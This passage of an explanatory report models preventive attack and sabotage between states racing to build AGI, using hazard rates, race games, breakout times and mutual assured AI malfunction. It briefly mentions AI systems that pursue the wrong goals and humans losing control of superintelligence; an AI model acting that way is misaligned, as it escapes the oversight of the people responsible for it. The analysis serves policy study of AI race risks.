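The inequality determines whether a government attacks, but a forecaster who doesn't know the government's costs can only give a probability. Let L be the perceived loss, the amount the government expects to lose by waiting even after the best concession its rival can make. Let C be the cost of attacking, in the same units. The government attacks if L is greater than C.

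Suppose that occasions to decide arrive at random at an average rate of ρ a year. An occasion might be an intelligence briefing, a diplomatic crisis or a rival's release of a new model. On each occasion, the cost of attacking is a fresh draw from a probability distribution F, since it depends on which targets are exposed, what allies would tolerate and who is in office. F(L) is the probability that the cost is below L, and so the probability that the government attacks on that occasion. The hazard rate is

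λ = ρ × F(L)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that ρ is 4 a year and the cost is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 100. A perceived loss of 2 gives a hazard of 4 × 0.02 = 0.08 a year, or an 8% chance of an attack within a year. A perceived loss of 10 gives a hazard of 0.4 a year, or a 33% chance.

The result depends heavily on how common low-cost attacks are. The table compares evenly spread costs with normally distributed costs (mean 50, standard deviation 15).

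| Perceived loss | Hazard per year, costs spread evenly | Hazard per year, costs in a bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.08 | 0.003 |
| 10 | 0.4 | 0.015 |
| 50 | 2 | 2 |

The two assumptions give the same hazard when the perceived loss is 50, but their hazards differ by a factor of 26 when it is 10. A forecaster who knew the typical cost of an attack would still know little about the hazard when the perceived loss is low, because that hazard comes entirely from the rare occasions when the cost is unusually low.

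The formula also assumes that a government's cost of attacking is drawn afresh on each occasion. Suppose the perceived loss rises steadily from 2 to 10 and costs are spread evenly. With fresh draws, the chance of an attack during the rise is 21% if the rise takes one year and 62% if it takes four. If the cost instead never changes, the government has a fixed but unknown red line, as in the earlier example. Given that it did not attack at a perceived loss of 2, the chance is about 8% whether the rise takes one year or four. Real governments are probably somewhere in between, since some costs, such as the risk of nuclear retaliation, change slowly and others change with each crisis.

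### Whether a larger lead means more risk

If a larger perceived lead means a larger perceived loss, the hazard of preventive attack rises with the lead. But a close race is also dangerous. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, models this danger, and Emery and colleagues summarise and extend it. Each team i has a capability xᵢ and chooses a level of safety sᵢ between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its performance is xᵢ − sᵢ. The team with the highest performance wins and builds the technology, which causes a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s, where s is the winner's safety level. The model treats the disaster as an accident, not an attack, and covers a single round, so it gives a probability of disaster but no hazard rate.

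We can solve the model for two teams that both know the gap Δ between their capabilities. Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, a disaster is worth 0, and a rival's safe victory is worth 1 − e, where e measures enmity. If the leader chooses safety level s, the laggard can win only by choosing a level just below s − Δ, which gives it a payoff of about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets (1 − e) × s. These payoffs are equal when s = Δ/e, so the leader chooses that safety level. The chance of disaster is therefore 1 − Δ/e if the gap is smaller than e, and zero otherwise, so a larger lead makes the race safer until the gap reaches e. With e = 0.5, a gap of 0.1 gives an 80% chance of disaster, a gap of 0.4 gives 20%, and a gap of 0.5 or more gives none.

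Knowledge of the gap can make this race more dangerous. Suppose two bitter rivals (e = 1) have capabilities that are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. If neither knows its own capability or its rival's, both choose full safety, because a small cut in safety is unlikely to change the winner, and the chance of disaster is zero. The chance rises to 33% if each knows only its own capability, and to 42% if both know both, because rivals who see that they are nearly level have the most reason to cut safety.

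Emery and colleagues traced this result to the assumption that the better performer always wins. They added a parameter for decisiveness, or how strongly a small advantage in performance determines the winner. More decisive races are usually more dangerous. When luck also affects who wins, public information about capabilities is often safer than private information. Teams that discover a wide gap compete less, which can outweigh the corner-cutting between teams that discover they are close. Risk is higher if the loser's system can also cause a disaster, partly because lagging teams cut more corners and partly because each team relies on the other's safety work. The information in this model is about how capable a rival is, whereas Fudenberg and Koh's firms benefited from learning quickly that a rival had stopped.

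In models that run over many periods, enmity can reverse the effect of the gap. Emery and colleagues report that, in a 2021 paper by Stafford and others, a larger gap raises the risk of disaster when enmity is high and lowers it when enmity is low.

Agreements to stop racing may also depend on the gap. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) models a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a laggard in return for the laggard giving up the most dangerous research. It compares this exchange with the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which states that renounce nuclear weapons receive help with civilian nuclear power. When technological preeminence brings high rewards, the rivals can avoid a race only if the gap between them is neither too large nor too small. If the gap is too large, the leader has no need to offer anything because the laggard cannot threaten to catch up, and if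 it is too small, the laggard has too good a chance of winning to give up.

Simple payments fail in Stafford and Trager's model for the reason Fearon gave. Once the leader is far enough ahead, it can stop paying, so a laggard that foresees this will not accept the deal. Sharing technology keeps the laggard close enough to resume the race if the leader cheats, which gives the leader a continuing reason to comply. Technology-sharing pacts can work even if neither side can monitor the other perfectly.

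The overall risk may therefore be lowest at a moderate lead. In an invented example, the hazard of an accident is 12% a year when the rivals are level and falls by one percentage point for each month of lead, while the hazard of preventive attack is 0.1% a year times the square of the lead in months. The total is 12% a year for level rivals, falls to a minimum of 9.5% at a lead of five months, and rises to 14.4% at twelve. A model whose hazard only rises with the lead would wrongly put the minimum at a tie.

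### Preventive attack on AI projects

*The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Burdette and Demelash, 2025) applies preventive-war theory to AGI. The AI research newsletter Import AI, quoting a version published by the American policy research organisation RAND, lists the main variables as the expected shift in the balance of power, the effectiveness of different preventive strategies, their costs, and whether leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable.

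All four variables fit into the hazard formula. The expected shift sets L. If an attack succeeds with probability s, its expected benefit is s × L, and the government attacks if this exceeds the cost C. Suppose that a cyberattack costs 1 and has a 10% chance of success, while a missile strike costs 60 and has a 90% chance. The cyberattack becomes worthwhile once L passes 10. The missile strike becomes worthwhile at about 67, but the cyberattack remains the better choice until L reaches about 74. As fear grows, the hazard of low-cost, covert disruptions rises first, and overt attacks become likely only when fear is much greater.

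A belief that war is inevitable can make attacking more attractive by removing the extra loss it would bring. At a perceived loss of 10, the missile strike has an expected benefit of 9, but a government would lose 60 by launching it, so it would normally reject the strike. If the government is certain that it will lose 60 in a war anyway, and that striking now would replace that war, the strike adds no loss and becomes attractive, even though the government's fear of AI has not changed.

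According to the passage Import AI quotes, preventive attack is most likely if leaders believe that AGI will bring explosive growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they expect change to be rapid and the first mover's advantage to last. Burdette and Demelash still consider war unlikely in absolute terms. They find an attack to preserve a monopoly on AGI relatively more likely than an attack to prevent one. The later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, reaches the same conclusion.

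In an attack to preserve a monopoly, the state that fears decline is the leader rather than the laggard. Its perceived loss rises as the lead narrows and the rival comes close to AGI. Burdette and Demelash consider this case more likely, perhaps partly because a state with AGI already knows what the technology can do, instead of having to act on a forecast, and could use it to make an attack cheaper or more effective. A hazard model needs one term that rises with the laggard's fear that the gap will widen and another that rises with the leader's fear that it will close.

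Burdette and Demelash give a ranking but no probability. Their judgement that the risk is low fits Fearon's own current view of AGI. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), he argues that AGI is unlikely to undo the effects of nuclear weapons. A successful first strike would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers and hidden warheads at the same time, and nobody could test the plan beforehand. The target could add decoys, isolate its command systems from outside networks or smuggle warheads into the attacker's country. A perfect missile defence would face similar countermeasures.

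Fearon compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side tends to win, and conflict between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear escalation. North Korea's economy is tiny, but its nuclear weapons make an invasion very unlikely. A nuclear-armed state can protect its vital interests almost as well after a rival gets AGI first, so the expected shift in power in his 1995 inequality is too small to justify an attack. The shift may be larger for states without nuclear weapons, and in disputes over territory that a nuclear power would not risk its cities to hold.

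Karl Mueller argues in the same volume that, for deterrence, the rate of progress towards AGI and the consequences of reaching it matter less than what decision-makers believe about them. Even if Fearon is right about submarines and decoys, a leader who disagrees with him could still attack. Mueller also doubts that China's leaders would necessarily want to stop American progress. They might prefer to follow closely behind and put the technology to use faster. The perceived loss would then be small even if the perceived lead were large, and espionage would serve them better than sabotage.

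Mueller describes three approaches to preventing an attack, each of which changes a different term of the formula. Protecting data centres and building spare capacity lowers the chance of success, s. Threatening retaliation raises the cost, C. Reassuring a rival, for example by sharing technology, lowers its perceived loss, L. Protection works less well when C is low, because a government has little reason to hold back from a cyberattack with almost no cost, even if its chance of success is tiny. Threats work less well if the attacker expects to stay anonymous. A threat to damage the attacker's own AI projects may also fail, because a state that is losing the race might accept damage to both sides' programmes. C can therefore fall as L rises, which makes the hazard grow faster than it would under a fixed distribution of costs.

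In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) prioritize resilience over both winning the race and slowing it down. An advantage of this advice is that it does not depend on an accurate estimate of anyone's lead.

### Whether faster progress would make attack less likely

In the same volume, Kreps and colleagues disagree about speed. Sarah Kreps argues that the main danger comes from a long period of ambiguity before AGI arrives, when each state is unsure what its rivals can do, what they intend and what would make them attack. Outsiders can count missiles, but much AI progress is hidden in private data, code and computing clusters. She points to the years from 1945 to 1962, when deep uncertainty between the United States and the Soviet Union led to repeated crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba. Faster development would shorten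 this period if governments can observe the progress. AGI might then reduce misunderstanding by helping leaders simulate how a crisis could escalate.

The first part of the argument holds only if the yearly hazard grows less than proportionally with speed (b < 1 in the previous section's formula). In preventive-war theory, the loss L from waiting until the next occasion to attack grows with speed, because power shifts further in the meantime. If the costs of attacking are spread evenly, the hazard grows in proportion to L, so b = 1 and faster progress leaves the chance of an attack before AGI unchanged. If low costs are rare enough for F to grow with the square of L, b = 2 and faster progress makes an attack more likely. Visible progress might lower the hazard by removing false fears, but it would not remove a justified fear of a fast shift in power.

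Kreps assumes that governments can see benchmark results, the size of training runs or similar signals, and she puts AGI 15 to 30 years away. She concedes that transparency creates a prisoner's dilemma, since a state that reveals its progress may lose out to one that hides it. Miles Brundage, another contributor, predicts that computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people by the end of 2027. On his timeline, the ambiguous period would be short anyway, and he considers the pace itself dangerous because competitors cut corners on safety and security. Fearon's argument about nuclear weapons does not depend on timing, but he finds it plausible that shorter timelines would be more destabilising because they increase the risk of panicked responses.

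### How noisy estimates cause false alarms

Errors in estimating a rival's progress can raise or lower the hazard even if they average zero. In the bell-curve example above, a perceived loss of 10 gave a hazard of 0.015 a year. Suppose the true expected loss is 10 but the government's estimate on each occasion has a random error with a standard deviation of 20. The spread of the costs and the spread of the errors combine to a standard deviation of √(15² + 20²) = 25, and the hazard rises to 0.22 a year, about 14 times as high. Occasional overestimates add far more risk than underestimates remove, because the hazard at 10 is already close to zero. The effect reverses if the true loss is above 50, because an attack is then more likely than not and an underestimate can prevent it. RAND researchers write in *Riesgos geopolíticos en una carrera hacia la inteligencia artificial general* that uncertainty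 about AGI might make the pressure to act especially strong, or might discourage leaders from taking great risks.

With a fixed red line, the risk of a false alarm grows quickly with repeated assessments. Suppose a government will attack if it estimates that its rival is more than 12 months ahead, and the true lead is 6 months. If its estimates have a standard deviation of 3 months, each assessment has a 2.3% chance of a false alarm. With four independent assessments a year, the chance of at least one false alarm that year is 9%. If the standard deviation is 6 months, that yearly chance is 50%. Repeated assessments add much less risk if the same mistake persists from one to the next, for example because every assessment relies on the same bad source.

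Most alarms can be false even when the intelligence is fairly good. Suppose that 1 rival in 20 really has a lead of 18 months and the other 19 have a lead of 6. If estimates of the lead have a standard deviation of 6 months and a government raises the alarm at 12 months, it will do so for 84% of the dangerous rivals and 16% of the others, and 78% of all alarms will be false. A government that understood this would demand stronger evidence, because it would need an estimate of about 21 months to be at least 50% sure that it faced a dangerous rival. But it would then miss about two thirds of the dangerous rivals, which a government that fears for its survival may refuse to accept.

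Sources disagree about how noisy the estimates are. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that China will track American AI development carefully and that American companies probably lack the security to prevent this. In that case, the lead China perceives would stay close to the true one. Kreps's view that AI is hard to observe from outside implies larger errors.

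Emery and colleagues summarise two relevant models of war. In Bas and Coe (2016), a strong state receives noisy signals about a rival's weapons programme, and the estimated time to completion predicts preventive war better than the mere existence of the programme. In Debs and Monteiro (2014), war is possible only if the state that is arming has private information about its capabilities. If its rival could see the effort clearly, the threat of an attack would deter the state from arming. Applied to AI, these results favour a trigger based on the expected date of a breakthrough, together with a measure of how much each side can hide.

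The errors may also be biased in one direction. Mueller points out that companies and individuals have strong incentives to attract investment by exaggerating what AGI will do, and that the American government has a relatively small voice. In the red-line example with a standard deviation of 6 months, if hype makes the rival look 3 months further ahead than it is, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year rises from 50% to 77%.

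## Races in which rivals can sabotage each other

A leader that expects sabotage may slow down, protect its project or hurry to finish before the rival notices, whereas the calculations of preventive attack assumed that the target would carry on as before. The rival will foresee some of this and adjust its own plans, so the hazard of sabotage depends on both sides' choices and on what each expects the other to do.

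### Why both sides may choose sabotage

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the race to AGI as a series of games between the United States and China. In the first game, each country chooses its policy once. Both economies would grow fastest if the two countries cooperated, but the equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

Invented payoffs show how this can happen. Suppose each country gets 10 units if neither sabotages the other. A country that sabotages its rival loses 1 unit in the effort, gains 3 units of business and influence, and does 5 units of damage to the rival. The table gives the American payoff first.

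| | China cooperates | China sabotages |
|---|---|---|
| United States cooperates | 10, 10 | 5, 12 |
| United States sabotages | 12, 5 | 7, 7 |

If China cooperates, the United States gets 12 by sabotaging and 10 by cooperating. If China sabotages, the United States gets 7 by sabotaging and 5 by cooperating. Sabotage is the better choice either way, and the same reasoning applies to China, so both end up with 7 when they could have had 10. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It can happen even if neither country fears or misjudges the other, because sabotage brings the saboteur a net gain of 2 but does 5 of damage to its rival, leaving each country 3 worse off when both do it.

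With fixed payoffs, both countries sabotage at once and with certainty, so this game doesn't produce a hazard rate. It produces one only if the payoffs change over time or the forecaster doesn't know them.

Root then adds "wonder weapons" that an AGI breakthrough might bring, repeated play, and pre-emptive strikes, which a country launches because it thinks the other is about to strike. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. The effect of repeated play is the least obvious, since repetition often helps rivals cooperate. In the invented game, suppose both countries promise to cooperate until one of them sabotages, and then to sabotage forever. A country that breaks the promise gains 2 units now and loses 3 units in every later round, so the promise holds if each round has at least a 40% chance of being followed by another. But if a wonder weapon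 raises the immediate gain from 2 units to 10, that chance must be at least 77%. The possibility that a breakthrough could soon end the contest lowers the chance of another round, which weakens the threat of later punishment.

Root's last game includes the accumulating risks of misuse, proliferation and AI systems that pursue the wrong goals, which could create conditions for cooperation. Suppose that any sabotage, by either country, exposes both to an extra loss of 3 units. A lone saboteur then gets 9, less than it would get by cooperating. Mutual sabotage is still an equilibrium because a country whose rival sabotages gets 4 if it sabotages too and only 2 if it cooperates.

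### Racing without sabotage

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar pair of outcomes in a model where countries can speed up but cannot sabotage each other. Two identical countries each choose a baseline pace or an accelerated pace that puts less effort into reducing risk. The country that develops AGI first receives V₁, and the other receives a smaller amount, V₂. Countries that choose the same pace are equally likely to win. If only one accelerates, the other's chance of winning falls to x. If either accelerates, both lose c, which stands for the risk of catastrophe.

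A country that accelerates alone raises its chance of winning from 50% to 1 − x, so it gains (0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) but loses c. If V₁ is 100, V₂ is 40 and x is 30%, the gain is 12. If c is 5, each country accelerates whatever the other does, and both get 65 when they could have had 70. If c is 20, both holding back is an equilibrium worth 70 to each country, but both accelerating is also an equilibrium, worth 50 to each. Once one country accelerates, both lose c regardless, so holding back only lowers the other's chance of winning. This assumes that a second accelerating country adds no risk, an assumption Abraham and colleagues list among the model's limitations.

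The game with the higher cost is a trust dilemma, in which each side wants to cooperate as long as the other does. In the example with c = 20, a country should hold back if it is at least 60% sure that its rival will too. Katzke and Futerman (2024) argue in *The Manhattan Trap* that the race to superintelligence is a trust dilemma. People who favour racing assume that superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage and that states care most about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that these same assumptions make a race extremely dangerous, because it raises the risk of war between great powers and of losing control of the technology.

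Abraham and colleagues also give their model a clock. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability p, so 1 − p is a hazard rate for AGI itself. Until it arrives, each country earns an interim return from ordinary AI progress, which is h per round if both hold back and f for a country that accelerates alone. If both countries commit to one pace for good, holding back is an equilibrium when

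[(1 − p)/p] × [(0.5 − x)(V₁ − V₂) − c] < h − f

The second bracket is the net gain from racing, which is 7 in the example with c = 5. To hold back, a country needs an interim advantage of 0.8 per round if AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each round, and 7 if the chance is 50%. As AGI seems nearer, ordinary returns matter less and either country becomes harder to restrain.

Countries that can react to each other have another way to cooperate. Suppose both hold back until one accelerates, after which both accelerate for good. The interim return is 3 if both hold back, 2 if both accelerate and 4 for a country that accelerates alone. With fixed commitments, holding back would not be an equilibrium at any p, because accelerating gives a higher return both in the meantime and at the end. The threat of punishment makes holding back an equilibrium as long as the chance of AGI arriving in a round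 is below about 43%.

The model keeps that chance constant, but Abraham and colleagues note that it may rise as knowledge builds up. Cooperation could then last for years and collapse near the end. Countries that expect the collapse would have less reason to hold back before it. Punishment also requires each country to notice when the other accelerates, and the model assumes it does so within one round.

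Suppose both countries in the example are accelerating and one can sabotage the other, forcing it back to the baseline pace. The saboteur can then keep accelerating alone, which gains it 12 units through a better chance of winning, or slow down as well, which saves it the shared cost c. It keeps accelerating if c is 5 and slows down if c is 20, in which case the sabotage is worth 20 units to it. A government that considers AGI very dangerous therefore has more reason both to agree to a joint slowdown and to sabotage a rival that refuses one.

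### When an attack is worth its cost

Sabotage can fail, and it can draw retaliation. As an illustration, suppose that a laggard's attack succeeds with probability 0.5 and sets the leader back 6 months. The attack costs the laggard 1 unit and, with probability 0.4, draws retaliation that costs it 10 more. The expected setback is 3 months and the expected cost is 1 + 0.4 × 10 = 5. Let m be the value to the laggard of delaying the leader by one month. The laggard attacks if

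m > (own cost + chance of retaliation × its cost) / (chance of success × setback)

which is 5/3, or about 1.67 units a month.

The value of a month's delay probably rises as the leader approaches a decisive advantage. Early in the race, the laggard can make up a lost month later, but near the end it may not get the chance. If m climbs steadily and the forecaster knows the numbers, the hazard is zero until m reaches 1.67 and then jumps. A forecaster who doesn't know m has to average over its possible values, as in the calculation of preventive attack. If the laggard considers an attack four times a year and m is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2 each time, one occasion in six leads to an attack. The hazard is then 0.67 a year, and the chance of an attack within a year is 49%. If the leader convinces the laggard that retaliation is twice as likely, the threshold rises to 3 and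 the hazard falls to zero. A forecaster who extrapolated from the past rate of attacks would miss that change.

Adding potential attackers can lower the chance of an attack. Suppose two laggards both gain from slowing the leader, m is 2.5 for each, and a second attack would add nothing. A laggard that attacks gains 7.5 and loses 5, while one that lets the other attack gains 7.5 and loses nothing. If they cannot coordinate, the equilibrium is for each to attack with probability one third. The chance that at least one attacks is then 56%, whereas a single laggard would certainly attack. With very many laggards, the chance falls towards 33%, because each relies on the others to attack. Laggards may also differ in their incentives. The IAPS analysis suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage American AI, since it has no other way to compete.

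### Slowing down, hardening and sprinting

Suppose that m is 2.5 when the leader works at full speed, so the laggard intends to attack, and that m falls in proportion to the leader's speed. At two thirds of full speed, m is 1.67 and the laggard no longer has a reason to attack. If the leader is 12 months from its goal at full speed, slowing down this much delays it by 6 months, while one attack would delay it by 3 months on average. A leader that cares only about its finishing date would therefore prefer to slow down only if it expected more than two attacks.

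The threat of sabotage therefore has to be repeatable. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (Barnett and Scher, 2025), a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, raises the possibility that it is not. As each side strengthens its defences, both could run out of sabotage methods that work, and a peace that depends on the threat would then end.

A leader can also harden its project. In the example, the laggard gives up sabotage once an attack's chance of success falls below one third. Spare capacity helps because the laggard does the same if a successful attack would delay the leader by less than 4 months. Frelinger and Mueller combine this kind of resilience with better means of countering a rival's AI-enabled forces. With these countermeasures, a country that has fallen behind can have less to fear from the leader, which lowers m and reduces its need for sabotage.

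Hardening takes time, however, and a rival can watch it happen. Suppose an attack has a 50% chance of success this year and will have a 10% chance once the leader has finished its defences. At m = 2.5, the laggard can expect to gain 7.5 − 5 = 2.5 units by attacking now, but to lose 3.5 by attacking later. A laggard that would otherwise have waited for better information has to decide before the defences are ready, so the hazard peaks while they are being built. Hardening can also make the leader lose its lead. The IAPS analysis points out that even effective defences would take a lot of time, effort and money, and the rival might catch up in the meantime.

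Companies run most frontier AI projects, and they may protect them less than their governments would like. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) model a similar problem among financial firms that depend on the same AI system. An attacker chooses when and where to strike, and attackers and defenders both become more capable over time. Removing a dangerous function protects a firm against every future attacker, whereas the firm has to improve its detection each time attackers improve. Firms underinvest in prevention because part of the benefit goes to others. The model's numbers are illustrative, and Nagaraj and Lee leave calibration as an open problem. If AI laboratories behave in the same way, the chance of successful sabotage will gradually rise unless somebody keeps spending to prevent this.

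The leader's third option is to sprint. Barnett and Scher define breakout time as the time a country needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level of AI capability. Rivals can deter a sprint only if they can detect it and respond within that time. If breakout takes 6 months and the rival needs 3 months to notice and 2 to respond, the sprint fails. If the rival instead needs 5 months to notice, the sprint succeeds. When the detection delay is uncertain, detection has its own hazard rate. If that rate is constant, the chance that a 6-month sprint goes unnoticed is 14% with an average delay of 3 months, 37% with 6 months and 61% with 12 months.

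Whether a sprint is worth the risk depends on what else the leader could have. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, examine agreements that countries would verify through tamper-resistant devices on AI chips. In their model, keeping the agreement is worth 1 to each side. Breaking it secretly starts an unrestricted race once the other side finds out. Losing the race is worth 0, and so is a catastrophe that harms both. The agreement is stable if

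value of winning × chance of avoiding catastrophe × chance that the first to break it wins < 1

Aarne and Petrie consider it reasonable to value winning at 1.5 at most and to put the chance of catastrophe in a race at 10% or more. At 1.5 and 10%, the agreement holds unless the first side to break it has a better than 74% chance of winning. If winning is worth 2, the limit is 56%. Quick detection brings the first side's chance of winning down towards 50%, because the other side starts racing almost at the same time.

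We can combine this with breakout time. Suppose that a sprinter wins for certain if nobody notices for 6 months, and that detection before then leads to an even race. The table gives the longest average detection delay at which the agreement still holds. In the last column, the rival also responds to detection with sabotage, which cuts the sprinter's chance of winning from 50% to 25%.

| Value of winning | Detection leads to an even race | Detection leads to sabotage |
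|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8.2 months | 14 months |
| 2 | 2.7 months | 6.7 months |

In this example, the ability to sabotage a cheater makes up for slow detection. The value of winning matters even more, and no inspection regime can measure it. Aarne and Petrie admit that their model treats defeat by a rival as no better than catastrophe, a view states would probably not share. If the loser kept a position worth 0.3, the limit of 74% would fall to 68%, because breaking the agreement would be less risky.

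An agreement also has to attract the leader. If its lead gives it an 80% chance of winning, it would refuse at these values. It would accept if it put the chance of catastrophe at 20%, which raises the limit to 83%, or if the laggard offered concessions that made the agreement worth more than 1.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that the threat of sabotage can keep the great powers from racing to superintelligence. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction between nuclear powers. Under MAIM, no state would make an "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance" because it would expect rivals to respond with preventive sabotage. According to the IAPS analysis, Hendrycks and colleagues present MAIM both as the situation that already exists by default and as one that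 governments should try to make more stable.

In hazard terms, MAIM would keep the rate of sabotage low because the rate would be very high if any state made a bid for AI dominance. A record without attacks is therefore hard to interpret. The threat may be so credible that nobody provokes an attack, or the rivals may lack the means or the will to carry one out. The first state to make such a bid would face a very high hazard in the first case and a low one in the second.

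Oscar Delaney, in the IAPS analysis, breaks the argument into three steps, with the United States in the lead and China considering sabotage:

- China expects near-total disempowerment if the United States alone develops superintelligence. He gives this about 70%.
- Given that fear, China attacks, and the attacks delay American AI by at least six months. He gives this about 60%.
- The United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. He gives this about 60% as well.

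Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25% for the whole sequence. The first two steps alone give 42% for sabotage that costs the United States at least six months. Delaney sets no time limit, so converting this to a hazard rate requires assuming one. The average hazard would be 5.4% a year if the 42% covered ten years and 11% if it covered five. His estimates also give a 17% chance that China's sabotage works and the United States does not back down, which is the most dangerous combination. These figures are one analyst's judgements, and he notes that the steps affect each other, since China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate.

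Delaney's second step describes a partial failure of deterrence, because if MAIM worked as well as nuclear deterrence has so far, the United States would hold back before China attacked anything. His 25% is therefore the chance that sabotage itself will slow AI, whereas Hendrycks and colleagues hope that the threat of sabotage will be enough.

### What the critics dispute

*Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, 2025), a RAND commentary, assesses MAIM. In a later essay, *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, one of the three sums up their main objection, that the threat is not credible because neither country could carry it out without nuclear weapons. This calls into question both the chance of success and the size of the setback. If a non-nuclear attack had a 10% chance of succeeding and would set the leader back 2 months, the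 threshold in the sabotage example would rise from 1.67 units a month to 25. The laggard would almost never attack, and the leader would have no reason to hold back.

The IAPS analysis, which draws on a reply to critics by Hendrycks and a colleague, answers that computing power is relatively easy to damage because a few sites now hold most of it. It gives a 60% probability to the claim that the United States would back down partly because a determined China could do somewhat effective damage without nuclear weapons. The disagreement is partly about time, since computing power may become much harder to damage after years of hardening.

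The objection about visibility concerns detection delay and breakout time. According to Barnett and Scher, rivals can probably see a lot now, because training a frontier model takes many thousands of advanced chips. But rivals would get very little warning if a modest amount of further training could turn an existing model into a dangerous one. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that tests of AI capabilities are imprecise and often wrong.

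IAPS replies that capability has risen fairly steadily and that even a rapid takeoff would probably last months or years, which would give China time to notice and respond. However, influential people in China are more sceptical than Americans that current methods will lead to superintelligence, so China might see every step of American progress without recognising its significance in time to act.

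Governments could lengthen breakout times and shorten detection delays by agreement. Barnett and Scher mention the Open Skies treaty, which allowed countries to fly reconnaissance missions over each other's territory, and the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, under which countries destroyed warships. By analogy, rivals could admit inspectors or dismantle data centres and chip factories. But AI systems that can do AI research might shorten breakout times even with few chips. Countries might then have to delete such systems, and proving that no copies remain looks difficult. Projects also need enough security to keep terrorists from stealing a model, but rival governments must still be able to monitor and sabotage them.

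Critics also say that MAIM has no clear threshold for an attack. Unlike a nuclear launch, which is unmistakable, AI research speeds up gradually. A leader could add computing power in small steps, none of which seems to justify a response. IAPS replies that an ambiguous threat can still deter. Russia, for example, does not know exactly what would make a NATO country shoot down one of its aircraft, but it would probably be more aggressive if it knew that nobody would shoot.

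An invented example supports both sides. Suppose each month of lead is worth 1 unit to the leader, and its rival will attack once the lead crosses a certain line. An attack would wipe out the lead and set the leader back another 4 units. If the leader knows where the line is, it stops just short of it and there is no attack. If it knows only that the line is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 10 months, its best choice is a lead of 3 months, which carries a 30% chance of attack. If it knew the line, its lead would average 5 months. Ambiguity makes the leader more cautious, but it also causes attacks that a clear line would have prevented. Each small step carries its own chance of crossing the line, so advancing gradually helps the leader only if it keeps the rival from noticing the crossing.

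If the laggard could hide its role well enough to cut the chance of retaliation from 40% to 10%, its threshold would fall from 1.67 to 0.67, and it would sabotage the leader much earlier in the race. But a leader that mistakes sabotage for an accident doesn't learn that it has gone too far, so it has no reason to slow down. MAIM therefore needs attacks that the target can trace, which are also the most likely to draw retaliation.

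False blame also weakens deterrence. Suppose the leader will blame the laggard for a serious failure with probability 0.2 even if the laggard has done nothing. Attacking then raises the chance of retaliation by only 20 percentage points, and the threshold falls to 1. A third country's sabotage or an unexplained breakdown could therefore make an innocent rival more willing to attack. Rendall and colleagues describe another danger of secrecy. A state may enter a confrontation without knowing that a cyberattack has already compromised its forces, so both sides expect to win.

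The escalation objection is about the cost of retaliation. Suppose the attack in the sabotage example also has a 1% chance of starting a war that would cost the laggard 1,000 units. Its expected cost rises from 5 to 15 and the threshold from 1.67 to 5. Even a small chance of war can outweigh everything else in the calculation. IAPS lists fear of escalation as a reason China might not attack at all, because data centres are so closely tied to the economy and the military that Washington could see an attack as more hostile than Beijing intended.

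The reply is that China would hold back its most destructive option at first. It could start with minor, deniable interference and move up an escalation ladder of increasingly severe responses, leaving time to negotiate after each step. This would also show the United States where China's red lines are. A China worried enough to attack would probably accept limits on its own AI, which would make a joint slowdown easier for the United States to accept. But American hawks might see backing down as weakness, and China has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Rendall and colleagues warn that a race would also speed up the automation of warfare, which leaves leaders less time in a crisis to decide between steps of the ladder.

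Advice on data centres depends on which danger seems worse. According to IAPS, people who favour MAIM over an American race could recommend building data centres far from cities and military bases, so that sabotage would kill fewer people and be less likely to start a war. They could also advise against the highest level of cybersecurity, to keep covert attacks feasible and make open ones less likely. Both measures make sabotage easier or less risky for the attacker. This makes the threat more credible, and sabotage more likely if the leader does not respond to the threat. People who favour an American race would harden data centres and threaten severe retaliation. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high in a world that relies on threats of sabotage. They add that both countries might still rush to build superintelligence for economic reasons, even if neither feared the other, and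 lose control of it.

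## Self-exciting disruptions: Hawkes processes

One act of sabotage can draw retaliation, which can draw a further attack. The sabotage games model such chains decision by decision, which requires knowing every side's payoffs. A forecaster who doesn't know them can instead let each disruption temporarily raise the hazard rate, without modelling the reasons. Hawkes (1971) set out the standard model of this kind, now called the Hawkes process, in *Spectra of some self-exciting and mutually exciting point processes*. He suggested epidemics as one use, because existing cases make further cases more likely. *Fifty years later* (Worrall, Browning and colleagues, 2022) lists earthquakes, crime, terrorism and finance among later uses.

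### The background rate and the kernel

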